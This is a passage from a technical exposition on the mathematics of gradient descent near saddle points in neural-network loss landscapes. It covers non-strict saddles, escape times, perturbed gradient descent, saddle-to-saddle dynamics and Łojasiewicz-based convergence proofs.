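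Another example from Anandkumar and Ge is x²y + y². The first non-zero term at the origin is y², so p = y². At the direction (1, 0), p is zero and curves upwards, so the test fails. But the flow quickly settles near the curve y = −x²/2, along which the loss is about −x⁴/4 and x' is about x³, so it moves away from the origin unless x starts at exactly zero. The test does not detect this escape because p contains only the y² term, which does not depend on x. The same problem arises whenever a Hessian has some positive eigenvalues, some zero ones and no negative ones, because p is then a quadratic that never goes below zero.

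The test also fails for the toy network once it has a fourth weight. Here P is minus the product of all four weights, and near (1, 0, 0, 0) it is approximately minus the product of the other three. All the curvatures of p are zero there, so the origin isn't weakly strict. The argument from conserved differences still works for any number of weights, and shows that the flow escapes for almost every starting point.

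Taming is also a strong condition. In a three-layer linear network with more than one neuron in a hidden layer, rotating that layer's neurons and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the network's output nor the size of the weights. Each rotation turns one stationary direction into another, so there are infinitely many. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg conjecture that the theorem holds without the finiteness condition.

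The difficulty is that u might keep moving forever along a continuum of stationary directions instead of staying near one. This cannot happen if the loss is analytic, as all polynomials are, and the flow converges to the saddle. René Thom conjectured, and Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved in 2000, that such a flow approaches its limit from a definite direction. With that result, countably many small neighbourhoods cover all the possible directions, and the rest of the proof works. Losses that are smooth but not analytic seem harder to handle.

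### Why depth produces these saddles

At the origin, where all the weights are zero, a linear network with H layers outputs zero, and small weights of size s change the output by only about sᴴ. With two layers, this change is quadratic and gives the Hessian both positive and negative eigenvalues, so the origin is a strict saddle. With three or more layers, the Hessian at the origin is zero. The origin still isn't a local minimum, because some small weights move the output towards the targets, so it is a non-strict saddle. The strict saddle property therefore fails for every linear network with three or more layers.

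The origin is not the only one. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, classified every stationary point of the squared loss under mild conditions on the data. The best linear fit to the data splits into components, which we can order by how much each one reduces the loss. At a stationary point, the network has learned some r of these components exactly and ignores the rest. There are three cases:

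- If the r components are not the strongest ones, the point is a strict saddle.
- If they are the strongest and r is the largest number that the narrowest layer allows, the point is a global minimum.
- If they are the strongest but the network has room for more, the point is a saddle, and whether it is strict depends on the individual layers.

In the last case, lowering the loss at second order requires changing two layers at once so that a missing component can pass through the network, and the unchanged layers must already let it pass. The saddle is non-strict if, whichever two layers are changed, some unchanged layer or combination of unchanged layers blocks every new component. Three matrices of rank r are enough for this, because changing two of them leaves the third to block the component. At the origin, r = 0 and every matrix has rank 0, so with three layers there is always one that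 blocks.

All the non-strict saddles lie at a few fixed loss values, one for each r below the maximum. With three or more layers, there are both strict and non-strict saddles at each of these values. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz expect the non-strict ones to be much rarer because they must satisfy extra rank conditions, but found that training stays near them longer.

The standard theorem therefore proves less for deep linear networks than it may appear to. Eftekhari (2020), in *Training Linear Neural Networks*, notes that from almost every start the flow converges to a point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, but this point might be the origin. The conserved differences rule out the origin itself for almost every start. In matrix form, Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ stays constant along the flow, where Wⱼ is the weight matrix of layer j. These differences are all zero at the origin, so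 the flow can converge there only if they are all zero at the start, and the set of such starts has zero volume.

Many proofs about linear networks, including Eftekhari's, assume a balanced start, meaning one where the differences are all zero. In the three-weight network, the balanced starts are the points with |x| = |y| = |z|, and the flow converges to the saddle from half of them. "Almost every start" refers to volume in the full parameter space, so it guarantees nothing about starts chosen from a set with zero volume, such as the balanced starts. Eftekhari's proof needs further restrictions on the start to exclude convergence to the saddle.

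### Can one remove or detect them?

Adding almost any small linear term to the loss removes all its non-strict saddles. Ubl, Hale and Yazdani propose this as a remedy in *Linear Regularizers Enforce the Strict Saddle Property*, and note that the losses of networks with two or more hidden layers lack the property. On x³, though, the result depends on the sign of the term. For small ε > 0, the loss x³ + εx has no stationary points, so the flow passes slowly through zero and continues downhill. The loss x³ − εx has the strict saddle property, so the escape theorem applies. But here the term replaces the saddle with a bad local minimum at √(ε/3), and the flow from every positive start stops there, almost exactly where it stopped before.

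Another approach is to use higher derivatives. Anandkumar and Ge gave the first efficient algorithm guaranteed to escape saddles where a descent direction shows up in the third derivatives. A point passes their test if the gradient is zero, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and the cubic term of the Taylor expansion is zero in every direction in which the Hessian is flat. A computer can check this quickly because it only has to test whether the cubic term vanishes in those directions. A cubic changes sign when its input does, so any nonzero value means that the loss decreases in that direction or the opposite one.

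The algorithm alternates a step based on the gradient and Hessian with a step based on the third derivatives. In the third-derivative step, it draws random directions from the nearly flat ones until the cubic term is large enough, which takes at most two tries on average. It then moves forward or backward along that direction, whichever lowers the loss. If the region below the starting loss is bounded, every limit point passes the test. The algorithm can also leave a local minimum, such as the one at 0 of x² − 100x³ + x⁴, because the cubic term is so large relative to the curvature. It can still stop at the origin of x²y + y², where descent appears only at fourth order.

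No efficient general method is known for deciding whether a point is a local minimum when the answer depends on fourth-order terms. A quartic, unlike a cubic, can be positive in every direction, so one has to decide whether it is ever negative. In *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) proved that one can decide in polynomial time whether a given point is a local minimum of a cubic polynomial. From degree four upwards the problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows one. They credit the quartic result to a 1987 paper by Murty and Kabadi, and strengthened it by showing that the problem stays hard even when all the coefficients are small.

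Deciding whether a critical point is a local minimum is NP-hard in general, because testing a matrix for copositivity reduces to it. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v with no negative entries, and testing for this is NP-hard. Since yᵢ² can be any non-negative number, substituting vᵢ = yᵢ² turns vᵀQv into a quartic in y that has a local minimum at the origin exactly when Q is copositive. The two-variable case is easy. For example, y₁⁴ − 2ay₁²y₂² + y₂⁴ has a local minimum at the origin when a ≤ 1 and a saddle when a > 1. With thousands of variables, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

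Like testing a given point, finding a local minimum is hard. Anandkumar and Ge showed this even for a smooth function whose global minimum lies within distance 1 of the origin. They add ‖x‖⁶ to a quartic so that the sum is bounded below. If the quartic is never negative, the origin is the only point that passes the fourth-order test. Otherwise, the sum is negative at every point that passes. An algorithm that always found such a point would therefore decide whether the quartic is ever negative, which is NP-hard. Ahmadi and Zhang proved in *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2020) that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a quartic polynomial has a local minimum.

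These are worst-case results about polynomials built to encode hard problems, so they don't show that the losses of real networks are this difficult. But they do rule out an efficient test that classifies every degenerate stationary point. Any general escape theorem for non-strict saddles will have to assume something about the loss, as the blow-up theorem does.

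## How long does escape take?

The escape theorems describe where the flow ends up as t goes to infinity, but they don't bound how long escape takes. A proof that uses them to exclude saddles, such as the one for two ReLU neurons, therefore gets no time bound from that step. The escape time depends on how steeply the saddle curves down and on how close the flow comes to the stable set. It can be far longer at non-strict saddles.

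### One strict saddle

Take a saddle with a single negative eigenvalue λ, and let h be the flow's distance from the stable set. Near the saddle h grows like h₀e^(|λ|t), as y did in the worked example. The flow leaves a ball of radius R around the saddle when h reaches about R, so the escape time is

T ≈ (1/|λ|) ln(R/h₀)

Near a saddle, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the displacement h along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ by 1 + η|λ| per step. It needs about ln(R/h₀)/(η|λ|) steps to grow h from h₀ to R. With several negative eigenvalues, the flow leaves along the direction whose displacement reaches R first.

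The escape time T grows only logarithmically as h₀ shrinks, so even a very small h₀ delays escape only modestly. Suppose h₀ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and R = 1. Then T exceeds t exactly when h₀ < e^(−|λ|t), which has probability e^(−|λ|t). The average escape time is 1/|λ|, and one start in a million takes longer than 13.8/|λ|. So escape from a random start near a single strict saddle is usually slow only if the downward curvature is weak. With λ = −0.001, the average escape time is 1,000 units.

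As in the worked example, there is still no worst-case bound on escape time. *Revisiting Normalized Gradient Descent* (Murray, Swenson and Kar, 2017) defines a saddle's escape time as the longest that any trajectory not converging to the saddle can stay in a given ball around it. For gradient flow, this time is infinite at every saddle.

### A chain of saddles

A random start is rarely very close to a stable set, but the flow can move close to one as it approaches a saddle. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a loss on which this happens repeatedly.

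Their basic unit has two saddles. While x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1, the loss is −γx₁² + Lx₂², with L > γ > 0, so (0, 0) is a saddle with escape direction x₁. Once x₁ passes 1, the loss becomes L(x₁ − 2)² − γx₂², which has a saddle at (2, 0) with escape direction x₂.

Du and colleagues worked with gradient descent, but the flow shows the same effect with less algebra. At the first saddle x₁ grows like e^(2γt), so the flow leaves after T₁ = ln(1/x₁(0))/(2γ). Over the same period x₂ shrinks like e^(−2Lt). The flow therefore arrives at the second saddle with x₂ = x₂(0)e^(−2LT₁), and by the escape formula it must stay there for a further

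(2LT₁ + ln(1/x₂(0)))/(2γ) ≥ (L/γ)T₁

The total time T₂ is at least (1 + L/γ)T₁. If there is a third saddle with its exit along x₃, then x₃ has been shrinking for all of T₂, and the total grows by the same factor again. After d saddles,

T_d ≥ (1 + L/γ)^(d−1) T₁

The full construction has γ = 1 and L = e, so the factor is 3.72. Passing ten saddles then takes at least 136,000 times as long as passing the first. To get a smooth loss defined on the whole space, Du and colleagues joined the quadratic pieces with polynomials, reflected the result in every axis so that the saddles lie in the interior, and extended it. The final function is bounded, and its gradient and Hessian have Lipschitz constants that grow only polynomially with d.

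If gradient descent starts at a point drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and the step size is at most 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, then with probability one it stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. A Gaussian start gives the same result with high probability. The 2016 theorem of Lee and colleagues still applies to this function, and descent does eventually escape in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it may not. With ten saddles and these constants, x₇ falls below 10⁻³²⁴ before descent reaches the seventh saddle. Double-precision arithmetic rounds such a number to zero, and descent then stays at that saddle permanently.

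The exponential time comes from repeatedly multiplying the time already spent. Du and colleagues also studied a single saddle at the bottom of a slope of length R, on which each step halves x₂. With their step size, descent takes about R steps to reach the saddle and about 1.7R more to leave it, so escaping one saddle takes a fixed multiple of the time already spent. They considered this example unnatural because slow escape requires starting extremely far away. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, argues that an exponential delay can occur on a non-pathological function of only two variables.

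This function rules out any general guarantee that randomly started gradient descent escapes saddles in polynomial time. It is weak evidence that training neural networks is slow in practice, because the construction works only if the escape direction at each saddle is a contracting direction at every earlier one. The minima also lie outside the cube from which starting points are drawn, and Du and colleagues left open what happens when they lie inside. They note that for some problems, such as computing matrix square roots, gradient descent from a reasonable random start stays away from all the saddles.

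### Random kicks

The chain is slow because descent arrives at each saddle absurdly close to its stable set. A small random move would undo that. In 2015 Ge and colleagues had shown that noise at every step gives escape in polynomial time, but their bound grows at least as fast as d⁴. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, add noise only when the gradient is small, and the dimension then enters only through logarithms. Their perturbed gradient descent works as follows:

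1. Take ordinary gradient steps, with η a small constant divided by ℓ.
2. If the gradient norm is below a threshold and there has been no kick recently, save the current point and add a random vector, uniform in a ball of small radius s.
3. Take a fixed number of further gradient steps. If the loss has not dropped by a set amount below its value at the saved point, stop and return the saved point. Otherwise carry on.

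The returned point is approximately stationary, in a sense that also rules out strong downward curvature. Suppose the Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most ρ‖a − b‖ between any two points a and b. An ε-second-order stationary point is a point θ with

‖∇f(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min(∇²f(θ)) ≥ −√(ρε)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The square root puts the two conditions on the same scale. Over a distance of √(ε/ρ), a slope of ε and a curvature of √(ρε) change the loss by similar amounts, and over that distance the Hessian can change by √(ρε), which is enough to cancel the curvature.

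In the worked example, the gradient norm fell to 0.0014 at a point near the saddle, but the second condition rules that point out. The Hessian has Lipschitz constant ρ = 12 on the region |y| ≤ 2, so for ε = 0.0014 the condition allows curvature down to about −0.13, while the actual curvature in y is about −1.

The theorem of Jin and colleagues assumes that

- the gradient is ℓ-Lipschitz and the Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz;
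- ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ (for a larger ε every point meets the curvature condition anyway);
- the gap Δ between the starting loss and the infimum is finite, and the user knows an upper bound on it, which the algorithm uses to set its thresholds.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, perturbed gradient descent returns an ε-second-order stationary point within

O( (ℓΔ/ε²) · log⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²δ)) )

steps, if the known upper bound on the gap is close to Δ. Plain gradient descent needs ℓΔ/ε² steps just to find a small gradient, so the kicks cost only logarithmic factors.

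Ignoring constants and logarithms, each step lowers the loss by about ε²/ℓ while the gradient norm is above ε. Near a saddle, the algorithm takes about ℓ/√(ρε) steps after a kick and requires the loss to drop by √(ε³/ρ) over those steps, which also averages ε²/ℓ per step. The loss can fall by at most Δ in total, so the number of steps is at most about ℓΔ/ε². This bound is finite only if Δ is, which excludes functions with no lower bound, such as x²/2 − y²/2.

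### Why the kick almost never fails

Suppose descent has reached a point with a small gradient and a curvature of −√(ρε) or less along some direction v. The kick lands somewhere in a ball of radius s. A landing point is stuck if the steps that follow don't lower the loss by the required amount. The stuck points include the part of the stable set inside the ball, plus points so close to it that escape takes too long. They therefore have positive volume, unlike the stable set. They form a narrow band in two dimensions and a thin pancake in three, bent because the Hessian varies.

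The exact shape of the stuck region is hard to work out, but Jin and colleagues only needed to bound its thickness. Suppose two landing points differ only along v, by at least δs/(2√d), and both are stuck. Descent cannot travel far without lowering the loss, so both runs must stay close to the saddle. But the gap between them grows by a factor of roughly 1 + η√(ρε) per step, and the algorithm runs long enough for the gap to become too large for both to stay there. So at least one of the points escapes. This is the stretching argument behind the center-stable manifold theorem, with a time limit added.

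The stuck part of any line parallel to v therefore has length at most δs/√d. Multiplying this length by the volume of the ball's central cross-section and dividing by the ball's volume shows that at most about 0.4δ of the ball is stuck. The factor of √d is needed because, in high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies within a distance of order s/√d from its central cross-section, so a thicker stuck region could contain most of the ball.

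After a kick, the distance from the stable set is typically about s/√d, whatever happened at earlier saddles. Each escape takes time proportional to a logarithm, and escaping d saddles in a row takes d times as long. Du and colleagues confirmed this on their own function in 5 and 10 dimensions. With gradient descent, each plateau was longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, which rose with L/γ. With perturbed gradient descent, all the plateaus had about the same length.

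*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to random estimates of the gradient, giving a bound of ε⁻⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, when these estimates are themselves Lipschitz. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) replaces the random kick with a search for the downhill direction. Close to a saddle, the gradient is nearly the Hessian times the displacement from the saddle, so the algorithm can find the negative curvature using only gradient evaluations. All of these algorithms deliberately add noise or a search, and their guarantees don't establish whether the ordinary noise of minibatch training has the same effect.

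An ε-second-order stationary point need not be near a local minimum. The loss e^(−y) has no minimum, and on it the algorithm returns some point beyond y ≈ ln(1/ε), where the slope is small. The guarantee also doesn't rule out returning a non-strict saddle. The three-weight loss ½(xyz − 1)² has a zero Hessian at the origin, so the origin is an ε-second-order stationary point for every ε. A kick there moves the weights a distance of about ε/ℓ, and escaping from that distance takes on the order of ℓ²/ε steps. The algorithm checks the loss after only about ℓ/√(ρε) steps, so for small ε it stops and returns the origin, which the guarantee allows.

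### Deep networks with small initial weights

At a saddle like that one, the flow has no exponential growth to rely on. Consider a chain of weights that multiply one another, in which r weights all start at a small value ε (now the initial scale, not a tolerance) and the product of the rest is about 1. Near zero the loss is approximately a constant minus Γ times the product of the r small weights, where Γ measures how strongly the targets correlate with the inputs. The derivative with respect to any one weight is then −Γ times the product of the other r − 1. If a is the common size of the small weights, the flow gives

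a' = Γa^(r−1)

For r = 1, a grows at a constant speed. For r = 2 it grows exponentially. For r ≥ 3, the quantity a^(−(r−2)) falls at the constant rate (r − 2)Γ, so a reaches a threshold ϑ after a time

(ε^(−(r−2)) − ϑ^(−(r−2))) / ((r − 2)Γ)

With Γ = 1 and ϑ = 1, the times are:

| Small layers r | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 |
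| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 333,000 | 333 million |

When r = 2, the saddle is strict and the escape time follows the logarithmic law. For r ≥ 3 the saddle is non-strict, and most of the escape time passes while a is still small. With r = 4, for example, a takes three quarters of the 5,000 time units to grow from 0.01 to 0.02.

Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same law holds for deep nonlinear networks under gradient flow. Their networks have a single output, a squared loss and a smooth activation function that passes through zero with positive slope, such as tanh or GELU. The first r layers start at scale ε and the others at order one. Up to constant factors, the escape time is 1/Γ for r = 1, log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2 and ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3. Here Γ = ‖E[yx]‖ is the length of the average of input times target, computable from the training data. The total number of layers affects only the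 constants.

The proof reduces the network to the toy equation. In a linear network, the conserved differences between neighbouring layers make the small layers grow together, so one number describes them all. A nonlinear activation breaks this conservation. Rawal and DeWeese derive an exact formula for the violation and show that it stays negligible until the network escapes, because the activation is almost linear for small inputs.

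Their experiments test the scaling rather than the absolute times. For each r from 1 to 6, they fitted the unknown constant at the smallest ε and then predicted the escape times at the other values of ε. The predictions agreed closely with simulated gradient flow. They repeated the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for r from 2 to 5, fitting the constant for each r on one MNIST run, and the predictions were also accurate on CIFAR-10. The predictions remained accurate under ordinary gradient descent and minibatch training. To check that Γ is the right measure of signal, they compared it with other summaries of the same data. Predictions of held-out times were off by about 0.8% on average with Γ and by 10% to 49% with the alternatives.

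The law applies only when Γ > 0. If the target is y = x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, then E[yx] = 0 and the law doesn't predict the escape time. It also doesn't cover ReLU networks or anything after the first escape. Finally, it assumes that the layers are initialized small, since a network whose layers all start at order one does not begin near this saddle.

### From saddle to saddle

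After leaving the first saddle, a network with small initial weights often heads straight for another. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, give an example that can be solved exactly. A model with two weights has the loss

(w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)²

The origin is a local maximum, (2, 0) is a saddle and (2, 1) is a global minimum. Near the origin w₁ grows like e^(16t) and w₂ like e^(4t). If both weights start at about 0.0007, the flow passes through these values:

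| t | w₁ | w₂ | loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 17.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 16.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.96 | 0.008 | 1.02 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 1.7 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The loss stays near 17 for a while, drops to 1, stays there for a while, and then drops to 0. Each drop corresponds to one weight becoming large, and the weight for the stronger signal grows first. Making the starting weights smaller lengthens both plateaus but doesn't change how sharp the drops are.

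The flow escapes this chain of saddles faster than it escapes the chain of Du and colleagues. Here w₂ grows the whole time the flow is near the origin, so it is already larger when the flow reaches (2, 0). The whole journey takes about ¼ln(1/ε) from a start of size ε. In the chain of Du and colleagues, the coordinate needed for the next exit shrinks instead. A sequence of saddles is therefore not slow in itself, and the escape time depends on whether the coordinates needed for later exits grow or shrink at the earlier saddles.

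In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) showed that the initial scale determines whether gradient flow starts near a saddle. As a linear network gets wider, random weights with variance well above 1/width start very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, while weights with variance well below 1/width start close to a saddle and far from every global minimum. They conjecture that, as the initial scale goes to zero, the flow visits a sequence of saddles at which the network computes matrices of rising rank, and stops when the rank is high enough. When they trained a four-layer network to fill in the missing entries of a 10×10 matrix of rank 3, they saw three plateaus. They proved only the first part of the path, from the origin to a saddle of rank one.

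Kumar and Haupt prove a similar result about the first stage for a broader class, homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L for a fixed L ≥ 2. Their theorem requires continuous gradients, so it excludes ReLU networks. While the weights are still tiny, they settle into a direction that correlates well with the targets. They then grow along a path that depends on this direction but hardly at all on other details of the initialization, and they come close to the next saddle if the path leads to one. From an initialization of size ε, growth along a settled direction takes time proportional to ln(1/ε) for L = 2 and to ε^(−(L−2)) for L > 2, as in the toy equation. Kumar and Haupt also prove, under further conditions, that neurons negligible at the first escape stay negligible until the next saddle, but they leave open what happens after that.

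*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of two-layer networks as a cycle. During a plateau, the dormant neurons slowly turn towards useful directions while staying small. Then one neuron grows rapidly, the loss drops, and the active neurons readjust before the next plateau. Kunin and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that alternates between the two phases, and prove that for diagonal linear networks it matches gradient flow as the scale of the initial weights goes to zero. The algorithm predicts that networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) learn waves of different frequencies one at a time, strongest first.

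*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that experiments on deep ReLU networks have also shown several plateaus, but theory for these networks has lagged behind. Learning doesn't always happen in stages. Rawal and DeWeese show that if the network has only one output, the target's features emerge together, in fixed proportions, as the network leaves the first saddle, because near the origin they all contribute to the same direction of growth.

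### Normalised gradient flow

The time near a saddle is long because the gradient is small there, and the path itself is short. Normalised gradient flow takes advantage of this by moving at speed 1 everywhere:

θ' = −∇f(θ)/‖∇f(θ)‖

Normalized gradient flow moves at unit speed along the same curves as gradient flow, so it passes near the same saddles in the same order and avoids converging to them from almost every start. Murray and colleagues prove that if the Hessian at the saddle has no zero eigenvalue, this flow spends at most 5√κ·R units of time in a small ball of radius R around the saddle, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue in absolute value. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension or on the distance from the stable set. For x²/2 − y²/2, starting at (1, 10⁻⁶), ordinary gradient flow takes 13.8 units of time to bring y to 1, while normalized flow takes just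 under 2, the length of the path. In the toy equation with r = 4, the Hessian is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, but normalized flow still gets from 0.01 to 1 in about 2 units of time, compared with 5,000 for ordinary flow.

Finite steps lose part of this advantage. With a fixed step length α, descent on x²/2 − y²/2 overshoots the y-axis and can end up jumping between x = α/2 and x = −α/2. Each jump triples y while y is tiny, so the number of steps needed to escape again grows with the logarithm of 1/y.

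Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, change the loss instead of the speed. They add a smooth penalty on negative eigenvalues of the Hessian. The new loss has a nonzero slope at the old strict saddles, so the flow passes through them without a random perturbation. Their guarantee assumes that the slope of the new loss doesn't vanish at bad points elsewhere. The method also computes the eigenvalues of the Hessian at every step, which takes a number of operations that grows like the cube of the number of parameters. For a network with a million weights, that is around 10¹⁸ operations per step.

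## Does the flow have to converge to anything?

The escape theorems give no information about a flow that has no limit. A flow can fail to converge by running off to infinity, as it does on x²/2 − y²/2, or by staying in a bounded region without settling down. For the losses of most smooth networks, one can prove that a flow that stays bounded always converges, and that a flow can run off to infinity only in a restricted way.

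### The energy identity

Integrating the loss's rate of change along the flow, −‖∇f‖², from 0 to t gives the energy identity:

f(θ(0)) − f(θ(t)) = ∫₀ᵗ ‖∇f(θ(s))‖² ds

Suppose f is bounded below, as squared error and cross-entropy are, and let D = f(θ(0)) − inf f. Then the left side is at most D, so the integral is too, however long the flow runs.

This bound keeps the flow from moving too far too fast. Its speed is ‖∇f‖, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the distance it covers in time s is at most

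√s · (∫₀ˢ ‖∇f‖²)^(1/2) ≤ √(sD)

A flow can stop existing at a finite time only by leaving every bounded region by then, as the flow on −y⁴/4 did. The bound rules this out, so the flow exists for all time. Bah and colleagues assumed existence for all time in their escape theorem for gradient flow, but it holds for any C² loss that is bounded below. Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*, extend the existence result to losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks.

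The identity also implies that the gradient becomes small at some times. If the gradient norm stayed above some number c up to time t, the integral would be at least c²t, so c is at most √(D/t). With D = 1, the gradient norm must drop to 0.001 or less at some point in the first million units of time. Letting t grow gives a sequence of times along which the gradient tends to zero.

The gradient can become small even when there is no stationary point nearby. The loss e^(−x) has no stationary point anywhere. A flow that starts at x = 0 follows x(t) = ln(1 + t), and the loss and the gradient norm both equal 1/(1 + t). After a million units of time, the gradient norm is about 10⁻⁶ and x has reached only 13.8. In the worked example, stopping when the gradient became small meant stopping near a saddle, but on this loss the stopping point is arbitrary because the loss keeps decreasing as x grows.

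### A bounded flow that circles forever

Suppose that the flow stays in a bounded region and that the loss is C². The curvature in that region is at most some L, so ‖∇f‖² changes at a relative rate of at most 2L. Because ‖∇f‖² also has a finite integral over time, the gradient must tend to zero. Every point that the flow keeps returning close to is therefore stationary.

If the stationary points are isolated, the flow can't keep moving between them and has to converge to one. Lee and colleagues use a similar condition to guarantee that gradient descent converges. But the minima of network losses usually form curves and surfaces, like the curve w₁w₂ = 1 in the two-weight network, and a flow might keep moving along such a set without converging.

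Haskell Curry described how this could happen in 1944. He imagined a surface with height zero on the unit circle and positive height elsewhere, with a gully that spirals towards the circle and winds around it infinitely many times. Gruen (2024), in *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture*, traces such "Mexican hat" functions from Curry through a 1982 textbook by Jacob Palis and Welington de Melo. Mahony (2004), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, presented an explicit one. In polar coordinates (r, α), it is zero for r ≥ 1, and for r < 1 it is

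f(r, α) = e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − a(r) sin(α − 1/(1−r²))]

where a(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴). The first factor is a hill that flattens out to zero at the circle. The bracket cuts a groove into the side of the hill, and the groove winds around infinitely often as r approaches 1.

If a flow starts where α = 1/(1−r²), this equation holds along the whole flow, as one can check by substitution. The flow moves outwards, and the angle α goes to infinity as r approaches 1. The loss along the path is e^(−α), which tends to 0, the global minimum. The parameters keep circling, and every point of the unit circle is a limit point. Near the circle α' is about e^(−α), so each lap takes more than 500 times as long as the one before.

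Gradient flow from other starting points just inside the circle also enters the groove and spirals along it. So the set of starting points from which the flow never converges has positive area, while the stable set of a strict saddle has zero area.

### Why bounded flows of analytic losses converge

The length of the path is ∫‖∇f‖, but the energy identity bounds only ∫‖∇f‖². When the gradient is small, its square is much smaller, so a path can have infinite length while the loss decreases by only a finite amount, as with the spiral.

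In the 1960s, the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved an inequality that closes this gap for analytic functions, meaning those that equal their Taylor series near every point. Around each stationary point θ* there are constants c > 0 and μ, with ½ ≤ μ < 1, such that

‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ c|f(θ) − f(θ*)|^μ

The inequality lets the gradient vanish at θ*, but limits how fast it can do so relative to the height of the loss above f(θ*). For y², the slope is 2√f, so the inequality holds with μ = ½. For y⁴, the slope is 4f^(3/4), so μ = ¾. Flatter functions need a μ closer to 1.

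The convergence proof goes as follows. A bounded flow has at least one limit point θ*. Let h(t) = f(θ(t)) − f(θ*), which decreases to zero. If h ever equals zero, the loss has stopped falling, so the gradient is zero and the flow has stopped. Otherwise, as long as the flow is close enough to θ* for the inequality to hold,

−(d/dt) h^(1−μ) = (1−μ) h^(−μ) ‖∇f‖² ≥ c(1−μ)‖∇f‖

The last term is c(1−μ) times the speed. Integrating from a time t₁ onwards gives

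remaining length ≤ h(t₁)^(1−μ) / (c(1−μ))

It remains to show that the flow doesn't leave the neighbourhood where this calculation is valid. We can choose a ball of radius ε around θ* inside that neighbourhood. At some time t₁, the flow is within ε/2 of θ* and h is so small that the bound on the remaining length is also below ε/2. The flow therefore can't reach the edge of the ball, so it stays inside after t₁. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the flow converges to θ*.

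For y⁴, the bound on the length equals |y|, the distance to the minimum. The exponent also determines how fast the flow converges. With μ = ½, convergence is exponential. For μ above ½ and a non-negative analytic loss near a point where it is zero, *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows* (2026) gives a distance to the limit of order t^(−(1−μ)/(2μ−1)). For y⁴ this is t^(−1/2), which matches the exact solution.

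The Mexican hat does not satisfy the inequality. All its derivatives vanish on the circle, and the loss near the circle is so flat that no exponent below 1 works.

This proof shows that the flow converges, but the limit need not be a minimum. For the loss x³, the inequality holds at 0 with μ = ⅔, and the flow from any positive start converges to 0, which is a saddle. Combined with the escape theorem, the proof shows that if the loss is analytic and has the strict saddle property, and its flows are bounded, then the flow converges to a local minimum from almost every start.

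Łojasiewicz published the convergence result in 1984, and people studying how surfaces evolve picked it up in the early 1990s. *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions* (Absil, Mahony and Andrews, 2005) extended it to discrete algorithms in which each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction of the gradient norm times the distance moved. Gradient descent meets this condition when its step size is small enough. Lee and colleagues rely on this theorem when they state that bounded iterates converge, but their proposition leaves out the theorem's assumption that the loss is analytic.

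### Are training losses coercive?

The convergence proof requires the flow to be bounded, which a coercive loss would guarantee. But the loss is not coercive for any unregularised network with a hidden neuron, including the two-weight one, contrary to Lee and colleagues' remark that most machine-learning losses are coercive. If the weights leading out of one hidden neuron are zero, the weights leading into it have no effect on the output, so they can go to infinity without changing the loss. This holds for any activation function and any data.

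ReLU networks have a further symmetry. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites this symmetry as the reason its convergence analysis needs a regulariser. Josz and Li also write that losses without a regulariser are usually not coercive.

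Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to a non-negative loss makes it coercive. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, so if that loss starts at c, the norm of the parameters never exceeds √(2c/λ). With λ = 10⁻⁴ and a starting value of 2, the bound is 200. If the activation and the loss function are also analytic, every flow converges to a stationary point of the penalised loss, which can be quite different from the original loss. For example, e^(−x) has a minimum only when the penalty is added.

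A loss that isn't coercive can still have bounded flows. In the two-weight network, w₁² − w₂² stays constant along the flow, and since the loss never rises, the product w₁w₂ stays bounded. The identity

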